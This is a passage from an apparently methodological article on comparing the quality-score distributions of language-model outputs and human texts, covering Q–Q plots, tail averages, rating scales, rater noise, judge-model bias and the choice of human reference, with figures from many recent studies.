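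A second experiment ranked five models by the toxicity of about 200,000 completions from each. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts.

### Averages and tails in harm scores

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) compared averages with tails. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three judge models rate each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Each rating h lies between 0 and 1, and the total score is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four kinds of harm. Higher scores are worse, so the bad tail is the upper one. Their main measure is the average score on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model.

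The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of a model's total score that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean harm score | Average of worst 5% | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
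| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

The rankings reported by Abhishek and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that averages obscure large differences in the tail. Ordering the 11 models by the mean and by the worst 5% gives the same list, except that two neighbouring models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, swap places. The 95% confidence intervals for their tail scores overlap. The means also differ more between the best and worst models, by a factor of about 14, compared with 5 for the tail scores.

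gpt-oss-120b ranks 7th and DeepSeek-Chat 8th on both the mean and the tail score, although the paper presents the pair as a "decision flip", in which the tail reverses a choice based on the mean. Their tail scores differ by 0.449, with a 95% interval from −0.229 to 1.250, so the difference may be due to chance.

An average of harm scores is more sensitive to rare failures than an average of quality scores. Most answers cause little or no harm and score near zero, so they add little variation, and the harmful answers largely determine the mean. In the central example, by contrast, ordinary outputs vary by a full standard deviation in both directions, which is enough to hide an effect of 0.06.

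### Complete failures in word puzzles

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) contains a clearer example of failures that form a separate group. Tuck and Verma tested models on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which the solver makes words from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. The F1 score combines the share of a model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that it finds, and is 0 when it finds none.

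At their best settings, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.761 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.680, and neither had a complete failure. The open-weight Qwen3 models mixed moderate scores with occasional zeros. On a Q–Q plot, the zeros would form a flat stretch at the left end, followed by a jump to the moderate scores. Tuck and Verma argue that a system with such failures needs different error handling from one that always gives a partial answer, even if the two have the same mean.

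Their results do not include such a pair with equal means. The largest Qwen3 model averaged only 0.343, so the average already showed that it was weaker, but not how the zeros contributed. One zero among 58 puzzles lowers that model's mean by about 0.006, which is less than the mean's standard error of about 0.020.

The failures were not always rare. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, the smallest Qwen3 model found no valid word in 88 of 174 attempts. Failures that frequent lowered the mean to 0.048, which is low enough to show the problem without a plot.

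### When a number is more useful than a plot

A summary number is better than a Q–Q plot for decisions that a team must make many times or for many models. Comparing 11 models in pairs would take 55 two-sample plots, while 11 tail values fit in one column. A team can also calculate a confidence interval for the number and set a fixed limit for releasing a model, which avoids arguments about how far a few points lie from a line.

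Abhishek and colleagues propose that a team consider only models whose average over the worst 5% is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 4, five of their 11 models pass. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have 95% intervals entirely below 4, so a cautious team would accept just those two.

The level of a tail average should match how rare the failures are. In the central example, the worst 1% of the model's scores average −6.01, compared with −2.67 for people. At the 5% level the gap is much smaller, −2.92 compared with −2.06, because four-fifths of the model outputs in that average are ordinary. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.42 also has a worst-5% average of −2.92, although it has no separate group of failures. On a Q–Q plot, that distribution gives a straight line steeper than the diagonal, while the central example gives a line close to the diagonal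 with ten points far below its left end. A team can use the plot to find where the failures begin, then choose the level of the tail average it will track. Neither the plot nor the average will reveal failures that are too rare to appear in the sample.

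## What the quality score does to the tail

A Q–Q plot compares scores, which measure quality imperfectly. A rater can give two very different failures the same score, and random rating errors can make the scores of a group of failures overlap with those of ordinary outputs. The shape of the lower tail therefore depends partly on the scale and the rater.

### Scales with a floor

In the previous section's central example, human scores follow N(0, 1), as do 99% of the model's scores, and the other 1% centre on −6. Raters might have to score this quality as a whole number from 1 to 5, giving a 1 to anything below −2, a 2 up to −1, a 3 up to 0, a 4 up to 1 and a 5 to the rest. About 23 of 1,000 human texts would then get a 1, compared with about 33 of 1,000 model outputs.

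The 1st percentile is now 1 for both the model and the human reference. On the two-sample plot, the lowest 23 pairs lie at (1, 1), on the diagonal, and the next ten lie at (2, 1). The ten failures used to be more than a standard deviation below the other outputs, but now they appear only as ten extra 1s. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in nearly one comparison in five. If the failures centred on −4 instead of −6, the ratings would hardly change, so the plot could not distinguish a harmful answer from a catastrophic one.

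Scores between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's probability that an answer is acceptable, have a similar problem. They pile up near the edge without quite reaching it. The usual remedy is the logit transform, which replaces a score s with the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

| Score | Logit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 |

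Scores of 0.01 and 0.0001 are too close to tell apart on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, but they are 4.6 apart on the logit scale. The logit transform multiplies small differences near a score s by about 1/(s(1 − s)), which is 4 in the middle of the scale and about 101 at a score of 0.01. It therefore stretches the bottom of the plot downwards and the top upwards. If the logits are normally distributed, the normal Q–Q plot of the raw scores flattens towards both limits, and the transform straightens it. The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about the tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that a toxicity classifier's bounded scores gave the false appearance of a heavy tail.

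The logit transform is useful only if scores still differ near the ends of the scale. A score of exactly 0 has a logit of minus infinity, and rescaling five-point ratings to the range from 0 to 1 turns every 1 into exactly 0. Replacing the zeros with a small number avoids the infinity but makes the depth of the tail arbitrary, because the failures are at −6.9 if that number is 0.001 and at −13.8 if it is 0.000001.

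Such limits also make a normal Q–Q plot hard to interpret by itself. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) tested the accuracies of 5,452 language models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and rejected normality for all 57, as well as for all 56 tasks in a benchmark of text-embedding models. Each of these scores summarises a model's performance on a whole task. Scores for single outputs are likely to be further from normal because no averaging smooths them.

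### Ties and steps

Whole-number ratings also produce ties. On a normal Q–Q plot, each rating forms a horizontal step, and the ends of the step show what share of the texts received it. On a two-sample plot, tied pairs overlap exactly. In the five-point example, the 1,000 pairs occupy only nine positions, so the reader cannot tell whether a marker represents ten pairs or 300 unless its size shows the count.

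Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found this in real ratings in *Beyond Better Ideas*. They collected 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and some without, and reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a regression that allows for lenient reviewers and strong teams, then examined the residuals (actual minus predicted ratings). Plotted against the predictions, the residuals form bands, because all ratings of 3 lie on one sloping line, all ratings of 4 on another, and so on. The normal Q–Q plot of the residuals departs from the reference line in the lower tail.

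The rating scale leaves more room for low residuals than for high ones, so the departure is not evidence of unusually bad proposals. The average rating was about 3.4, which puts a 1 2.4 points below it and a 5 only 1.6 above. The plot also pools the proposals written with and without AI, so it cannot show whether one group has the worse tail.

A finer scale helps less than its number of levels would imply. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judge models score 15,406 responses in several formats. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values when scoring from 0 to 100, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Two randomly chosen responses had the same score 10% to 14% of the time, as they would on a scale with seven to ten equally used levels. With ratings from 1 to 5, ties were about as frequent as on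 a scale with three or four such levels. The 0–100 scale therefore offered two to three times the resolution of the 1–5 scale, although it has about twenty times as many levels.

Steps of five points are large compared with the gaps a team may be looking for. In the earlier example, the model's scores have a median of 72 and a standard deviation of 7, while the human scores have a median of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. At the 5th percentile the model is 1.3 points worse, but a judge that rounds to the nearest five gives both the model and the human 60, which hides the gap. At the 1st percentile the true gap is 2.7 points, but rounding turns the model's 55.7 into 55 and the human 58.4 into 60, a gap of 5.

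Many judge models' scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), responses that people preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judge models with workers' ratings, a Llama model gave almost everything an 8. With such a judge, nearly every point of a two-sample plot would lie at (8, 8), on the diagonal, whatever the quality of the texts.

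One remedy is to replace the judge's most likely rating with the expected score, which is the sum of each possible rating times the probability the judge gives it. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 90% chance of deserving a 1 and a 10% chance of deserving a 2, and gives another answer 55% and 45%. The most likely rating is 1 for both, but the expected scores are 1.10 and 1.45. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that expected scores can separate assessments that the most likely rating merges, and Gondara and colleagues note that they would make even coarse scales effectively continuous. However, expected scores can hide possible catastrophic failures among mediocre answers, because an answer that the judge considers equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5 gets a 3.

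### What survives a change of scale

Quality has no natural unit. A team could report logits instead of probabilities, or square every positive score, without changing which of two outputs is better. Let h be any continuous, strictly increasing function, and apply it to both the model scores M and the human scores H. The side of the diagonal on which each point lies cannot change, and the proof takes two lines:

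1. Because h keeps scores in order, Q_h(M)(p) = h(Q_M(p)) and Q_h(H)(p) = h(Q_H(p)).
2. Because h is strictly increasing, h(Q_M(p)) < h(Q_H(p)) exactly when Q_M(p) < Q_H(p).

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the first line's rule for samples, where it holds for any nondecreasing function. *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) extends it to general distributions and gives the continuity conditions. Rounding never decreases a score's rank but can merge neighbouring scores, so it can move a point onto the diagonal but never across it.

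Interpolated points are an exception. In the earlier plot with four human texts and six outputs, the human score of 61 was matched with a model score of 40, interpolated between 32 and 64. A function that stretches the scale steeply enough between 61 and 64 would move this point above the diagonal. Applying the function to the interpolated quantiles instead of the raw scores avoids this.

The shape of the Q–Q curve depends on the scale used for the scores. Suppose human scores follow N(0, 1) and model scores follow N(0, 1.4²). The next table shows the same scores on three scales. The function −e^(−y) stretches the low end of the scale, and e^y stretches the high end.

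| Scale | Human 1st percentile | Model 1st percentile | Human 99th percentile | Model 99th percentile | Shape of the two-sample plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −2.33 | −3.26 | 2.33 | 3.26 | Straight line |
| −e^(−y) | −10.2 | −26.0 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Frown |
| e^y | 0.10 | 0.04 | 10.2 | 26.0 | Smile |

The model is worse than the human reference at the 1st percentile and better at the 99th on all three scales. But its scores have normal tails on the original scale, a long tail of failures on −e^(−y) and a long tail of successes on e^y. The two means are equal on the original scale, but the model's is lower on −e^(−y) (−2.66 against −1.65) and higher on e^y (2.66 against 1.65). First-order dominance depends only on which side of the diagonal the points fall on, so it holds on every scale or on none, while a second-order ranking can change with the scale.

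A team can report that its model is worse than people at the 1st percentile as long as higher scores mean better texts. To call the model heavy-tailed, the team must also argue that a ten-point drop means the same loss of quality at the bottom of the scale as in the middle, and few scoring guides give any basis for that.

Education researchers face the same difficulty when they compare groups of pupils across different tests. In *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, Ho and Haertel (2006) call a comparison metric-free if no increasing transformation of the scores changes it. In *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, Ho (2009) connects such comparisons with the P–P plot, which stays the same after rescaling because both coordinates are shares of texts.

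All of this assumes that the same function applies to both samples. A judge breaks this assumption if it treats the two groups differently, for example by favouring its own outputs. In the study of research proposals, the human reviewers gave the same average score, 3.605, to proposals written with and without AI, while GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76. The evidence that this gap differed between GPT-4.1 and the reviewers was borderline when Chen and colleagues averaged each proposal's ratings (p = 0.059) and stronger when they analysed the six criteria together (p = 0.011).

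Asking a judge model to use a different range can also do more than rescale its scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical ranges and converted the results to a common scale from 0 to 100. If the judge had only changed units, the converted scores would have agreed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 100 and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. Across all tasks and ranges, 14% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points from their value on the 0-to-5 range, and 6% moved by more than 20. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a shift of 20 points in 6% of scores could easily create or hide a tail, so a team should score both samples with the same prompt and range.

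### Noise in the ratings

Two raters often disagree about the same text, and a judge model can disagree with itself. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges scored each response ten times, and the scores changed with the random seed. The simplest description of this is X = T + U, where X is the observed score, T is the average that the text would get over many independent ratings, and U is the error of one rating. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from T:

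r = Var(T) / Var(X)

Noise widens the whole distribution, and normal noise also makes its shape more normal. Excess kurtosis measures the second effect. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, so it is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for one with heavy tails.

Suppose U is normal and independent of T, and measure both from their means. Write σ_T² and σ_U² for their variances. Expanding (T + U)⁴ and averaging gives

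average of X⁴ = average of T⁴ + 6σ_T²σ_U² + 3σ_U⁴

Three times the squared variance of X is 3σ_T⁴ + 6σ_T²σ_U² + 3σ_U⁴. Subtracting it leaves the average of T⁴ minus 3σ_T⁴, which contains no noise at all. Dividing this by the squared variance of X instead of that of T multiplies the result by r², so

excess kurtosis of X = r² × excess kurtosis of T

With a reliability r of 0.6, only 36% of the excess kurtosis remains. Skewness is multiplied by r^1.5, which leaves 46% of it. *Skewness and kurtosis unbiased by Gaussian uncertainties* (2013) corrects both measures for normal errors of known size.

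In the central example, noise at a reliability of 0.6 reduces the model's excess kurtosis from 6.6 to 2.4. In a sample of 1,000 outputs with ten failures, the noisy scores of the failures range from about −8.1 to −3.9, and the lowest score among the other outputs falls from about −3.2 to −4.5, so the plot no longer shows a gap between the two groups. The noise has less effect on the difference between the model and the human reference, which falls from 1.37 to about 1.04 at the 1st percentile if the human scores have the same amount of noise.

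Averaging several ratings of each text recovers much of the shape of the quality distribution. If a single rating has reliability r, the mean of k independent ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so averaging five ratings raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.88 and preserves 78% of the excess kurtosis. Both samples need the same number of ratings per text. If model and human quality both follow N(0, 1), but each model output has one rating and each human text has five, the 1st percentile of the scores is −3.00 for the model and −2.48 for humans. The model then appears to have worse failures only because its scores are noisier. Averaging repeated scores from one judge model does not remove mistakes that the judge makes every time.

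The r² rule covers only normal noise that is independent of quality. A rater who occasionally enters a 0 by accident adds a heavy tail instead of hiding one. Near the floor of a bounded scale, errors can only go upwards, so the noise depends on quality. The rule also does not apply to distributions with infinite kurtosis, such as the t with 3 degrees of freedom. The far tail of such a distribution stays heavy under normal noise, because the noise's own tails fall off so quickly, but a sample may be too small to include values that far out.

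### Matching marks without matching judgement

Two raters can also produce nearly the same distribution of scores while disagreeing about which texts are good. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI models with five experienced human markers on short physics essays, marked out of 100 in steps of five. The models marked the essays with no guidance, then with the marking scheme, then with the scheme and example essays with their human marks. In the last column below, the AI figures compare the models' average mark with the human average for 55 scripts of five essays each, and the human figure is the average for pairs of markers.

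| Markers | Mean | Standard deviation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66.3 | 6.1 | 0.05 |
| AI, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 0.09 |
| AI, marking scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | −0.04 |
| AI, scheme and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 0.03 |

The examples reduced the average error of the models' combined mark from 13.4 points to 3.2, less than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. But the ranking it produced remained unrelated to the human one. Yeadon and colleagues warn that a marker can come this close to the human marks by learning where marks usually fall, without learning to tell good essays from bad. They illustrate this with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order reproduces the distribution exactly but ranks the essays backwards. On a two-sample Q–Q plot of the two sets of marks, every point would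 lie on the diagonal, because the plot sorts each set before pairing them.

If both sets of marks were roughly normal, the 1st percentile would be about 52 for the human markers and 54 for the AI, even though the AI's average is lower, because its marks are less spread out. A team that used AI markers for a model's essays and human markers for the reference could therefore conclude that the model's worst essays were better than people's, even if the essays were equally good.

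The human markers hardly agreed with one another either (the reliability of a single mark was 0.035), so the essays are weak evidence that the AI markers lacked judgement. By the r² rule, about 0.1% of any excess kurtosis in essay quality would remain in one marker's scores, and about 2% in the average of five, so we can learn almost nothing about the essays from the tail of such marks.

Where the task had clearer standards, the AI markers could rank the work well without matching the distribution of human marks. On scientific plots from a laboratory course, their rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91, but their marks had a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points, compared with 21.8 for the human marks.

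A team therefore needs to check whether the judge and people agree on the worst texts, using a sample that both have scored. Chen and colleagues did this for proposals that answered the same research question. Individual human reviewers identified the panel's weakest proposal for 75% of the questions, GPT-4.1 for 60% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 35%. Qwen 2.5 72B identified it for only 40%, although its scores were on average as close to the panel's as an individual reviewer's were.

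## The human or training reference

Whether a point below the diagonal is worrying depends on whose work the reference contains.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied research proposals) compares feedback on students' programming answers from OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants. On a scale from 0 to 10, o1's feedback averaged 8.50, the best assistant's 9.63 and the weakest's 5.97. A team would conclude that o1 is worse than people if it used the best assistant as its reference, and better if it used the weakest. The nine assistants together averaged 7.91, slightly below o1.

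### What the reference stands for

If a model would take over work that people do now, the natural reference is those people's ordinary output. Chen and colleagues argue for this choice in education because most students receive average rather than exceptional teaching. The plot then shows whether using the model would make bad work more or less common.

A reference of expert work sets a higher standard, but selection has often removed its lower tail. Suppose the manuscripts in a field have normally distributed quality with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and journals publish the best 10%. The published papers then have a minimum quality of 76.4 and a median of 78.2. A model whose papers match the whole set of manuscripts would be about 8 points below the published papers at the median and 18 points below at the 1st percentile. The model produces weak papers no more often than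 humans do, and the gap widens towards the left of the plot only because editors rejected the weak human papers.

One person's repeated work shows how consistent that person is. Someone who has worked with the same editor for years knows roughly how bad that editor's worst work is, and may want to know the same about a model.

Comparing output with the training data, rather than a human reference, tests whether the model reproduces the distribution it learned from, including that distribution's faults. A model trained on a lot of poor text could match its training data perfectly and still fail often.

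### How pooling widens the human distribution

Most human references combine texts by many writers. If each writer contributes the same number of texts, the variance of the pool has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within writers + variance of the writers' averages

Suppose each writer's scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the writers' averages have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4. The pooled scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. The next table compares them with a model whose scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of 4, assuming all the distributions are normal.

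| Scores | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 1st percentile | 0.1th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All writers pooled | 5 | 61.8 | 58.4 | 54.5 |
| Model | 4 | 63.4 | 60.7 | 57.6 |
| One average writer | 3 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 60.7 |

The model looks safe when its outputs are plotted against the pooled human texts, because the left end of the curve lies above the diagonal, but that end falls below the diagonal when the same outputs are plotted against an average writer. The worst 1% of the pooled texts come mainly from weak writers, whose averages are around 61.5. An employer can stop hiring those writers, but every user of the model is exposed to its failures.

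Survey answers can vary much more across a population than across one person's repeated responses. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Within a question, 61.2% of the variance came from stable differences between people, and the other 38.8% was noise that changed between occasions. One person's repeated answers would therefore spread about √0.388, or 0.62, times as widely as the population's. A language model that answered on behalf of these people had a median spread of 0.58 times the human one. Its answers look far too uniform compared with the population's, but they vary about as much as one person's repeated answers would.

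Pooling several models may widen the distribution much less than pooling several human writers. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human news writers differ more from one another in their grammar than from a language model, while the models differ little from one another. If quality varies in the same way, ten pooled writers and ten pooled models are not equivalent references.

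A team can check for this problem by drawing a separate curve for each writer on the overlaid normal Q–Q plot. If the writers' curves lie far apart, the pooled curve describes none of them. Plotting half of the writers against the other half also shows how far two human samples differ. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses held-out human responses as a benchmark of this kind to measure how much of the range of human answers a model covers. The held-out humans also covered unusual answers less well than typical ones, so part of the models' shortfall came from the task. The models still fell further behind the human benchmark on unusual answers than on typical ones.

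### Matching the tasks, raters and selection

A difference in tasks can look like a group of rare failures. Suppose a model and people both average 70 on ordinary tasks and 50 on a rare, hard kind, with a standard deviation of 5 on each. If 5% of the model's tasks are hard and none of the people's are, the 1st percentile of scores is 45.8 for the model and 58.4 for people. The two-sample plot drops steeply at the left, although people would have done just as badly on the hard tasks.

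The simplest way to avoid a mismatch in tasks is to give people and the model the same prompts. Where this is impossible, a team can compare texts of the same kind. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) does this for linguistic features, comparing human and model texts within each register, or kind of writing. For quality, a team can draw a separate Q–Q plot for each task, though each plot will have a smaller sample.

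Teams also need to select the model outputs and the reference texts in the same way. In *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) took many of their AI essays from a public dataset. Its makers had removed near-duplicates and implausible outputs, keeping about 10% of what the models wrote. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues then generated more essays and filtered them in an equivalent way. A filter like this may discard failures that a Q–Q plot should reveal.

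The same raters should score both sets of texts the same number of times, without knowing the source of each text. The feedback study came close to this design. The researchers divided 90 student answers to 15 questions about what a piece of code does into three groups of 30. They gave each group to three assistants, while o1 commented on all 90. Each answer received three human comments and one from o1, for totals of 270 and 90. Three of the authors rated every comment from 0 to 2 on five criteria, without knowing its source. Each comment's final score was the sum of its median ratings on the five criteria.

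Even so, the raters may sometimes have guessed the source, because o1's comments averaged 61 words while seven of the nine assistants averaged fewer than 40. The assistants and o1 also had slightly different instructions, because the researchers finished the scoring guide after the assistants wrote their feedback but before o1 did.

### Where the model's low scores were rarer

No published study appears to plot the quality of generated and human text together on a Q–Q plot. Several studies report shares or standard deviations, which partly describe the curve.

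In the feedback study, 79% of o1's comments and 62% of the assistants' scored 8 or more. Between the 21st and 38th percentiles, o1's scores are therefore at least 8 and the assistants' are at most 7. On the two-sample plot, the points for these percentiles lie above the diagonal by at least 1, so o1's moderately poor comments were better than the assistants'. With only 90 comments from o1, the study provides little evidence about failures as rare as one in a hundred.

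The assistants' low scores came partly from habits. The weakest assistant typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution, although the instructions said not to reveal it. Another rarely mentioned what the student had got right. Chen and colleagues think training might bring all nine up to the level of the best. If it did, a reference of trained assistants would have a much shorter lower tail, and o1 might no longer look better.

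o1's advantage was also not uniform. Every assistant sometimes wrote better feedback than o1 on the same student answer, and the best often wrote the best feedback of all. That assistant was a co-instructor on the course with a particular interest in teaching. The number of semesters that the assistants had taught was almost unrelated to their scores (correlation −0.05), so choosing the most experienced people would not necessarily have produced an expert reference.

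### Where the model's low scores were more common

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, found the opposite for economics research. The study compared 912 papers that AI systems produced from start to finish with 41 human papers from two leading journals. One of its judge models sorted the ideas into four levels.

| Level | AI papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 22.9% | 73.2% |
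| Strong | 65.1% | 26.8% |
| Fair | 10.4% | 0% |
| Limited | 1.5% | 0% |

No point lies above the diagonal on a two-sample Q–Q plot of these levels, so the human papers are rated at least as high as the AI papers at every quantile (first-order dominance). The lowest 12% of AI papers are rated Fair or Limited, but no human paper is rated below Strong. If human papers had the same rate of Fair or Limited ratings, the chance of finding no papers rated that low among the 41 would be about 0.5%.

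The AI papers also scored lower for execution, averaging 3.84 out of 5 compared with 4.38 for the human papers. About 36% of them scored below the weakest human paper on ideas, execution or both. Only seven, or 0.8%, scored above the median human paper on both.

These results compare the AI papers with a highly selected reference. Li had no sample of ordinary or rejected manuscripts, so the human lower tail is missing. The tasks differed too. The AI systems chose their own research questions, and 74% of their papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. Li had the AI papers as source files and converted the human ones from PDF. The judges of ideas had also learned from the prestige of the journals where past papers appeared, so they may favour the kind of paper that leading journals publish.

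This reference is suitable for deciding whether AI papers are ready for a leading journal, but it cannot show whether AI systems produce more bad papers than economists do.

### When the formula creates the difference

Inoshita and colleagues scored the originality of 1,375 essays by school pupils and 1,000 by language models on the same two topics. The means were nearly equal, at −0.015 for the pupils and −0.001 for the models, but the standard deviations were 0.345 and 0.534, which suggests very different tails. If both distributions were normal, the least original 1% of essays would score below −0.82 for the pupils and below −1.24 for the models, and the two-sample Q–Q plot would be a straight line with a slope of about 1.55.

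Most of this pattern comes from how the researchers calculated the score. They measured the rarity of each essay's structure, claims and evidence, and the depth of its reasoning. They standardized each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged the four results and multiplied the average by a quality score between 0 and 1.

The published figures imply that the two groups were standardised separately, which gives each group a mean near zero however original its essays are. One human essay has a reported score of 1.41. Recalculating that score gives 1.40 with the human means and standard deviations, and 1.59 with those of all the essays combined. If the AI essays were also standardised against the human figures, their mean would be about −0.74 instead of −0.001. The agreement between the two groups' means is therefore not evidence that they are equally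 original.

The difference in spread has a similar cause. The quality score averaged 0.998 for the models and 0.609 for the pupils, so multiplying by it left the models' scores almost unchanged and pulled most of the pupils' scores towards zero. Dividing each standard deviation by its group's average quality score roughly corrects for this. The results are 0.54 for the models and 0.57 for the pupils, so the models' spread is no longer wider.

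The separate measures are more informative. Claim rarity averaged 0.037 (SD 0.025) for the models and 0.170 (SD 0.076) for the pupils, so the models' claims were more conventional and varied less in rarity. However, about 99% of AI essays received the maximum quality score. GPT-4.1-mini assigned those scores and had also written some of the AI essays, so the result may partly reflect a bias toward its own kind of writing.

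### Judges that favour model text

Judge models often give higher scores to text from language models than people do. When o1 rated the programming feedback, it scored its own comments higher than the human raters had and the assistants' comments lower. It also rated two assistants about equally, although people had given them averages of 9.63 and 7.03. Pairs of human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.55 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The kappa between o1 and the human raters was only 0.31 to 0.41.

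Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), a study of essay scoring, judge models tended to rate essays by other language models above human ones, including the judges that most accurately predicted the scores of human essays. Chen and colleagues cite research that attributes the bias to familiarity: judges give higher ratings to text that is predictable to them, which includes text from models with similar training.

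Even a small bias in the judge can hide a bad tail. The earlier model with a median of 72 and a standard deviation of 7 scores 2.7 points below people at the 1st percentile. If a judge adds 1.5 points to every model output and takes 1.5 from every human text, the model's 1st percentile is 0.3 points above the human one, and the model appears worse only over the lowest 0.6% of the distribution instead of the lowest 16%. The slope of the line is still 1.4, so a reader could still see that the model's scores are more spread out, but comparing the line with the diagonal would no longer reveal the bad tail.

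The bias may vary between answers. If a judge rewards predictable prose, it may overrate a fluent answer that is wrong while correctly penalising a garbled one. The model's fluent failures would then be missing from the lower tail.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human experts on a representative part of the data. A random sample may contain too few failures to assess the tails, so a team should also have people rate the texts that the judge scored lowest. The random sample is still necessary because only it could include failures that the judge scored highly.

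Self-preference cannot explain every difference, because the language models that judged the papers in the economics study preferred the human ones. In head-to-head comparisons of complete papers, a Gemini model chose the human paper 82.9% of the time.

### Survey answers with missing tails

When language models imitate survey respondents, their answers usually vary too little. Ahn and colleagues compared the standard deviations of model and human answers to each question in four datasets. The median ratio of model to human standard deviation was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of them but 0.99 in the fourth, a US political survey. The answers are opinions and self-reports rather than quality scores, so a low answer is not a failure. The lack of variation still matters because a team might use simulated people to build a cheap human reference.

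Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found that the lower tail can be almost absent from model output. They compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 simulated ones, matched for age, education, region and sex, on 14 questions about digital skills. The real adults chose the lowest of four answers 21.5% of the time for computer skills and 13.7% for mobile devices. The model, gpt-oss-120b, chose it 0.2% and 0.3% of the time. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% of the real adults gave the lowest answer to every computer question, while none of the simulated ones did.

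The results for mobile devices show how a standard deviation can mislead when one tail is missing. The standard deviation of the model's estimated skill levels was 0.73 times the human one, but the interquartile range, the width of the middle half, was 0.97 times the human one, so the narrowing was mostly outside the middle half. On a two-sample plot, the middle would have a slope close to 1 and the left end would flatten well above the line, because the model left out the people with the lowest skills. Changing the instructions, reversing the order of the answers and adding information about each person's use of technology did not restore the missing tail.

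If simulated writers have the same gap, a reference made from them would lack the worst texts that real people write. A real model's failures would then look worse than they do when compared with real people's writing.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, measured the whole distribution with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of numerical scores, this is the average vertical distance between the two-sample Q–Q curve and the diagonal:

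W = ∫₀¹ |Q_M(p) − Q_H(p)| dp

In one study, models were asked to imitate 52 young Koreans who had said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions. The best model's distance from the human answers was 1.467 packs. Pooling all the human answers, regardless of promotion, gave a distance of 0.641, although this baseline was tested on the same answers it was built from. The model with the smallest error in average quantity had a distance of 1.810, so matching the mean did not ensure a matching distribution. Most models were closer to a baseline that gave everyone the average answer than to the pooled human answers, because the models' answers varied too little.

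The Wasserstein distance cannot replace the plot when failures are rare. In the central example, where 1% of outputs fall 6 standard deviations lower, the whole curve lies below the diagonal, so the distance equals the difference in means, which is only 0.06 standard deviations.

A model can also match the human distribution without answering correctly for each person. Ahn and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained further on people's answers. The training raised the model's spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its predictions captured less of what made each person's answer to a particular question distinctive. A Q–Q plot would show the improvement in spread but not this loss, because it doesn't record which answer belongs to whom.

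### Training text as the reference

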